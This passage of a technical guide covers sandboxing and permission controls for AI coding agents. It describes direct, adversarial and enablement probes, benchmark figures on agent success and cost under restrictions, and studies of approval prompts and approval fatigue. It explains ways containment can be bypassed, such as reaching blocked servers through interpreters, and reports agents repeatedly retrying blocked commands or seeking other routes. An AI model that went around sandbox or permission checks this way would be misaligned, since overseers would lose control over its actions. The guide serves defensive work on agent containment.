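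For the agent stage in the example, the probes might look like this:

| Kind of probe | What it tries | Result needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Starting a blocked program, reading a dummy secret, writing to a system folder, contacting an unapproved test server | Every attempt fails with the expected error |
| Adversarial | The same effects through child processes, interpreters and other network routes | Every attempt fails |
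| Enablement | Running one Python test and one Node.js test, saving a file in the project folder, viewing the Git history, contacting the model service | Every attempt succeeds |

The adversarial probes are the most informative. If the team blocks `curl` but forgets the network rule, the direct `curl` probe still passes, while an adversarial probe reveals the omission by reaching the test server through Python.

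Enablement probes, which check that permitted actions succeed, help the team detect a broken network in the job. When the network is broken, every attempt to contact a forbidden address fails, so a test suite made only of prohibited actions would pass even if the restrictions didn't work. A forbidden test server might also be down, so the team should first contact it from an unrestricted machine, then check in the job for the specific error that the restriction produces. In Boundary-Bench, for instance, the proxy answers a request for an unapproved domain with an HTTP 403 error.

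A workable order for each job is:

1. Start a fresh machine from the approved image and finish all setup.
2. Apply the restrictions, and stop the job if any of them can't start.
3. Run all three kinds of probe under the agent's account and inside its sandbox.
4. Delete the probes' files, including the dummy secret.
5. Start the agent only if every required probe gave the expected result.

The third step is easy to get wrong because GitLab's setup script runs outside the sandbox and Copilot's setup steps run outside the firewall, so a probe in either place would test the wrong environment. In a job the team writes itself, the script that starts the agent can first start the probes in the same way. For its own flows, GitLab suggests a separate test flow that prints evidence of what the sandbox permits. The team can run such a flow after every change to the image, the network rules or the machines.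 Between tests, it can rely on the 19.6 setting and an outer firewall, since a successful test in one job doesn't prove that the next job has the same protection.

The quick probes should run in every job, because the machine may differ from the one used for the previous job. A longer set can run on a schedule and before each update of the image, the agent or the policy. Both sets need new probes whenever the team adds a restriction. Passing shows that the tested restrictions work, but an untested route may still be open. Boundary-Bench measured the cost of its policies, not how well they resist attackers.

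A failed direct or adversarial probe should stop the job, because a restriction is missing and usually nobody is watching. If the agent ran anyway, its output could look normal. A failed enablement probe should also stop the job, since the agent might otherwise spend an hour rebuilding a missing tool or commit code it couldn't test. Boundary-Bench treats a required probe's failure as a fault in the machine, not in the agent, and tries again with a fresh sandbox. The team can likewise retry once on a fresh machine. If the second machine fails too, the agent should stay off until someone repairs the configuration or restores the last image and policy that passed.

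## Measuring the cost to developers and agents

Restrictions that pass every probe can still slow a team down, and they do so in four ways:

- Legitimate work stops because a rule blocks a program, file or address that it needs.
- Developers spend time answering approval prompts.
- Somebody has to maintain the rules and decide on exceptions.
- The agent retries or looks for another way, which uses more of the model and raises the bill.

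A change often reduces one of these burdens and increases another. If a team turns its "ask" rules into refusals, developers see fewer prompts but more work stops. A sandbox also reduces prompts, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because somebody has to configure each new capability. A team that counted only prompts would miss both the stopped work and the added configuration.

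### What to record before and after a change

| Cost | What to count | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked work | Hours lost to mistaken blocks, and tasks the agent failed because of them | Block logs, requests for exceptions, short notes from developers |
| Approval prompts | Prompts per session, seconds until an answer, and dangerous commands refused | The agent's session logs, and occasional planted tests |
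| Upkeep | Hours spent on rules, and how long each request waited | The rules' version history and the exception records |
| Model spending | Total model cost divided by the number of tasks solved | Invoices, and a fixed set of test tasks |

A count of blocks is a poor measure of lost work because it includes correct blocks. The team can review a sample of blocks and count each one as mistaken if somebody later approved the same program for the same task.

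Everyday records also mix the effect of the restriction with the effects of other changes that month, such as a new model. For agents, the team can isolate the restriction's effect by running the same tasks under the old and new settings. It could take twenty bugs it has already fixed, restore the code to its state before each fix, and have the same version of the agent attempt each one three times under each setting. The tests that came with each original fix then show whether the agent succeeded.

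A trial of this size, with 60 runs per setting, gives only a rough answer. If about three-quarters of the runs succeed, chance alone can easily make two equally good settings differ by 15 percentage points. The trial would reveal a broken setup but could miss a five-point drop in the success rate. The logs of the failed runs are often more informative than the totals, because they show whether the agent ran into a restriction.

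### Twelve agents under three policies

*Permission Denied* measured how much restrictions hinder agents on a much larger scale. It tested 12 models, each with its own agent software, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public benchmark of command-line work such as building a compiler or setting up a Git server. Each model attempted every task three times under each of three policies, for a total of 9,612 scored attempts.

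- Under the control policy, the agent ran as root with an open network and writable files.
- Under the non-root policy, it ran as an ordinary user, while the network and files stayed open.
- Under the strictest policy, it ran as an ordinary user who could not gain privileges, most folders outside its workspace were read-only, and the network was limited to a fixed list of 205 domains plus the agent vendor's own address.

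The agents received no warning about any of this and saw only ordinary system errors.

The points lost and the increases in cost in the table below were calculated from the published success rates and costs. Grok Build is xAI's coding agent, and Terminus-2 runs models from several companies.

| Model | Agent software | Success under control | Points lost, non-root | Points lost, strictest | Rise in cost, strictest |
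|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 83.9% | 11.6 | 9.7 | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 79.0% | 13.8 | 15.7 | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 71.9% | 15.3 | 18.0 | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 73.4% | 13.1 | 18.3 | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 74.9% | 12.0 | 11.6 | 33.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 79.0% | 13.1 | 11.2 | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 77.5% | 9.3 | 12.3 | 34.8% |
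| Kimi K3 | Terminus-2 | 72.3% | 12.0 | 17.6 | 46.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminus-2 | 73.4% | 13.8 | 17.6 | 30.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | Terminus-2 | 56.9% | 11.6 | 16.5 | 34.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | Terminus-2 | 59.6% | 12.8 | 15.4 | 35.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok Build | 82.0% | 9.0 | 7.1 | 167.3% |

Under the strictest policy, every pair solved fewer tasks (by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points) and cost more (by 16.0% to 167.3%). Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but by far the largest increase in cost, while Luna had the smallest increase in cost but nearly the largest drop in success. Each task was attempted only three times, so differences of a point or two between pairs mean little.

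#### Cost per solved task

The cost per solved task reflects both the higher bill and the drop in solved tasks. Without restrictions, one pass through the 89 tasks cost $13.28 for Luna with Codex, which solved about 64 of them (71.9%), so each solved task cost about $0.21. Under the strictest policy, a pass cost $15.41 and Luna solved about 48 tasks, which raised the cost to about $0.32 per solved task. The table shows the same calculation for both models with both kinds of agent software.

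| Model and agent software | Control | Non-root | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna with Codex | $0.21 | $0.28 | $0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with Grok Build | $0.42 | $0.37 | $0.45 |
| Grok 4.5 with Grok Build | $0.63 | $1.26 | $1.85 |
| Grok 4.5 with Codex | $0.90 | $1.70 | $2.19 |

The total bill can be misleading because it doesn't account for how many tasks the agent solved. Luna's bill with Codex rose by 16%, but its cost per solved task rose by 55% because it solved fewer tasks. With Grok Build, Luna's bill fell by 20% under the strictest policy, but its success rate also fell, from 34.5% to 25.5%.

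#### Most of the loss came from losing root

For Luna with Codex, running as an ordinary user instead of root accounts for 15.3 of the 18.0 points lost. The network list, the read-only folders and the tighter limits on privileges together account for the other 2.7. Losing root also accounts for at least two-thirds of the loss in every other pair. Four of them did slightly better under the strictest policy than under the non-root policy, which may well be due to chance.

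These figures probably overstate the loss on a laptop, where an agent usually runs under an ordinary account that has no root privileges to begin with. They apply better to CI jobs that run as root, though a team can avoid some of the loss there by installing system packages in an earlier stage.

The study doesn't measure how much blocking programs hinders developers and agents, because none of its policies listed programs. Its strictest policy changed network, file and privilege limits together, so their separate effects are unclear too. ShellPlan's tests come closer because they compared harmless tasks with and without a gate, but most of the losses came from unsupported shell features rather than blocked programs. To measure how much its own list hinders work, a team would have to run the same tasks with and without the list, keeping the sandbox unchanged.

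#### Where the extra failures came from

Seven of the 89 tasks could not be solved without breaking the strictest policy. Six required changes to system locations that the policy made read-only, and the seventh needed a file from a website outside the permitted domains. On the remaining 82 tasks, the losses were smaller, from 2.4 to 13.5 points. A team should look for such tasks in its own work and give them to a person or a differently configured job, because an agent will spend money on them with no chance of success.

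Across all 12 pairs, success on the 82 solvable tasks fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

| Outcome on the 82 solvable tasks | Control | Strictest |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

About 59% of the additional failures were timeouts, and 37% were solutions that failed the checks. Agents hardly ever gave up because of a restriction. Successful runs with restrictions took 13% more time and used 26% more tokens (the units of text that companies bill for) than successful runs by the same pair on the same task without them. A time limit chosen before restrictions are added may therefore be too short.

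Some runs failed because the checks were faulty. In one task, the agent had to build the database program SQLite, and the original check looked for it only in locations that an ordinary user couldn't write to. Under the strictest policy, no run passed. After the researchers changed the check to also look in the agent's workspace, 80.6% of runs passed. A team's own tests may contain similar assumptions, so it is worth reading a few failures before blaming the agent or the policy.

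*Permission Denied* also found that agents' success fell less on tasks where the benchmark's own reference solution still worked under the strictest policy. On these 50 tasks, success fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be chance. On the 32 tasks where the researchers had to write a new solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A team can do a similar check, without an agent or model fees, by running its usual setup, build and test commands under the new policy. Any command that fails points to work that is likely to become harder.

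#### Paying for retries

Under the strictest policy, runs with at least one network refusal averaged 10.5 of them, while runs with at least one privilege refusal averaged 1.4. The researchers estimate that 62% of the network refusals came from repeated attempts to reach an address the policy had already blocked in the same run. Some of these retries were not the agent's decision, since package installers often retry automatically.

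Clearer error messages can reduce this waste. Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, describes how agents in Cursor kept repeating a blocked command without asking for the permission it needed. Cursor's developers changed the output to name the restriction that blocked the command and sometimes suggest asking for permission. Haugland reports that agents then recovered much better from blocked commands, but gives no figures. The agents in *Permission Denied* got only bare system errors, so its results may overstate the burden of restrictions in products whose error messages explain why a command was blocked.

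### Approval prompts

Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, according to the most widely quoted figure. It appears in Anthropic's account of its model-reviewed auto mode, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* attributes it to telemetry (automatically collected usage data). Neither source gives the period covered or the number of users. Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%.

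#### What an approval rate can't show

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people approve carelessly, because most of what an agent proposes is harmless. If 1 prompt in 100 is for a dangerous action, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 99%, which is higher than either of Anthropic's figures.

The approval rate is also a poor measure of how many dangerous commands a reviewer catches. Suppose developers also refuse 2% of harmless commands, perhaps because they have changed their minds about the task. A developer who catches 90% of the dangerous commands would then approve 97.1% of all prompts, and one who catches only 14% would approve 97.9%, a difference of just 0.8 percentage points.

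Users who approve more actions may also supervise the agent more closely. According to Anthropic, experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Approvals aren't good evidence of trust, though. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. A tool that inferred a developer's preferences from past approvals could therefore get them wrong.

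#### Testing whether people notice

Planting a dangerous command is a better test. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding exercise and at one point replaced the text of a harmless prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue, where people pay less attention as prompts accumulate.

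This is much stronger evidence than the 93%, but the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Another limit is that Anthropic published the result to support making auto mode the default. It reports that auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Besides fatigue, reviews can fail because prompts leave out details that users need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the command; some reports involved both. A prompt normally shows a command, but not which files it will change. When Claude Code presents plans for approval instead, users reject 39% of them, according to Anthropic. This may be because plans give people more to disagree with, but plans are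 also easier to read.

A team testing its own approval prompts should measure how often people approve unsafe requests and how often they refuse legitimate ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) provides a useful design, in which 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four approval screens. The study covers decisions on both kinds of request, decision time and workload. A screen that made people refuse everything would catch every unsafe request, so a fair comparison has to include legitimate ones.

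#### How far sandboxing reduces prompts

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84% internally. It doesn't explain how Anthropic measured this, and Anthropic's own engineers may not be typical users. In Cursor, sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, according to Haugland. The two figures measure different things in different products, so they don't show which sandbox is better. Both suggest a large reduction in interruptions, but a team's own figure will probably depend on how often its agents need the network.

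Fewer prompts are an improvement only if something else limits the damage an agent can do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that automatic approval inside a sandbox works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. The number of prompts also falls when people turn them off. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission checks, so a team should record the share of such sessions along with the number of prompts.

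Auto mode reduces prompts but occasionally blocks harmless actions. In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, and the agent normally has to retry once after each mistake. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic says auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans submit about 25% more pull requests. People who adopt auto mode may already use agents more, so that comparison can't show how much it helps.

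### Upkeep and developers' own work

*Permission Denied* gives some idea of how many exceptions even a generous network list might need. Its 205 domains came from a default list for Claude Code, with none added for particular tasks. The reference solutions needed 30 outside domains in total, and only 9 were on the list. A team in this position might expect 21 requests for exceptions.

Most of those exceptions were unnecessary. The network list alone made only one task impossible, since the other missing files had equivalents on permitted domains. Reviewers can therefore look for an approved source before granting an exception. If they don't, the agent may find one itself, and the team pays model fees for the search instead of paying for upkeep.

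Denylists need a different kind of upkeep, because someone has to add the commands they miss. Chen and Lin found that denylists missed an average of 217 commands for reading files. Even before anyone installs new software, checking and adding these at three minutes each would take almost 11 hours.

Exceptions that developers make for themselves don't appear in the central records. According to Anthropic, developers can add to the list of commands that Claude Code runs outside its sandbox, even when their employer manages the other settings. The team should count these entries on each laptop, because a growing number suggests the official rules no longer fit the work.

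None of these figures measures how much time human developers lose when application control blocks their own programs. *Permission Denied* tested agents, and the figures from Anthropic and Cursor concern people supervising agents. A team has to collect this number itself, for instance by asking developers who request an exception how long they were stuck.

### A formula for the monthly cost

The four costs can be added up for a month:

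*M* = *r* × (*B* + *Q* + *U*) + *S*

- *M* is the monthly cost.
- *r* is what an hour of a developer's time costs.
- *B* is the number of hours lost to blocked work, including agent tasks that a person had to finish.
- *Q* is the number of hours spent on prompts, which is the number of prompts multiplied by the average time each takes.
- *U* is the number of hours spent on upkeep.
- *S* is the month's model spending.

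The cost of a change is *M* after the change minus *M* before it, for the same amount of work. Model spending already includes failed attempts, so adding them separately would count them twice.

Suppose the twelve developers with the Python server and Node.js front end give their agents 1,200 tasks a month and add a sandbox and an allowlist. An hour of developer time costs $90. Before the change, each developer answers 40 prompts a day for 20 days, spending 10 seconds on each. All the numbers are assumptions except the 84% reduction in prompts, which is Anthropic's figure.

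| Cost | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks that fail because of the restrictions | None | 24 tasks, 45 minutes each | +$1,620 |
| Mistaken blocks of developers' own programs | None | 40 blocks, 15 minutes each | +$900 |
| Approval prompts | 9,600 prompts | 1,536 prompts | −$2,016 |
| Upkeep | 2 hours | 12 hours | +$900 |
| Model spending | $1,200 | $1,440 | +$240 |
| Total | $3,780 | $5,424 | +$1,644 |

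The restrictions cost this team $1,644 a month, or $137 per developer. If the sandbox removed only 40% of the prompts, the cost would be $2,700. If the agents failed 5 more tasks per 100 instead of 2 more, it would be $4,074, so in this example a few extra failures cost more than the whole increase in model spending.

The time per prompt matters most. Ten seconds is enough to read a command and press a key, but a developer who has turned to other work also needs time to resume it. If each prompt takes a minute in all, the same change saves the team about $8,400 a month. The team should measure this number first, for example by asking a few developers to note for two or three days what each prompt interrupted.

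The formula leaves out the harm the restrictions prevent. At $1,644 a month, they cost about $19,700 a year. If a stolen publishing token would cost the team $200,000, the restrictions would have to lower the yearly chance of such a theft by about 10 percentage points to pay for themselves. A reduction that large is much more plausible on a machine that publishes releases and reads strangers' pull requests than on a laptop that holds no such token.
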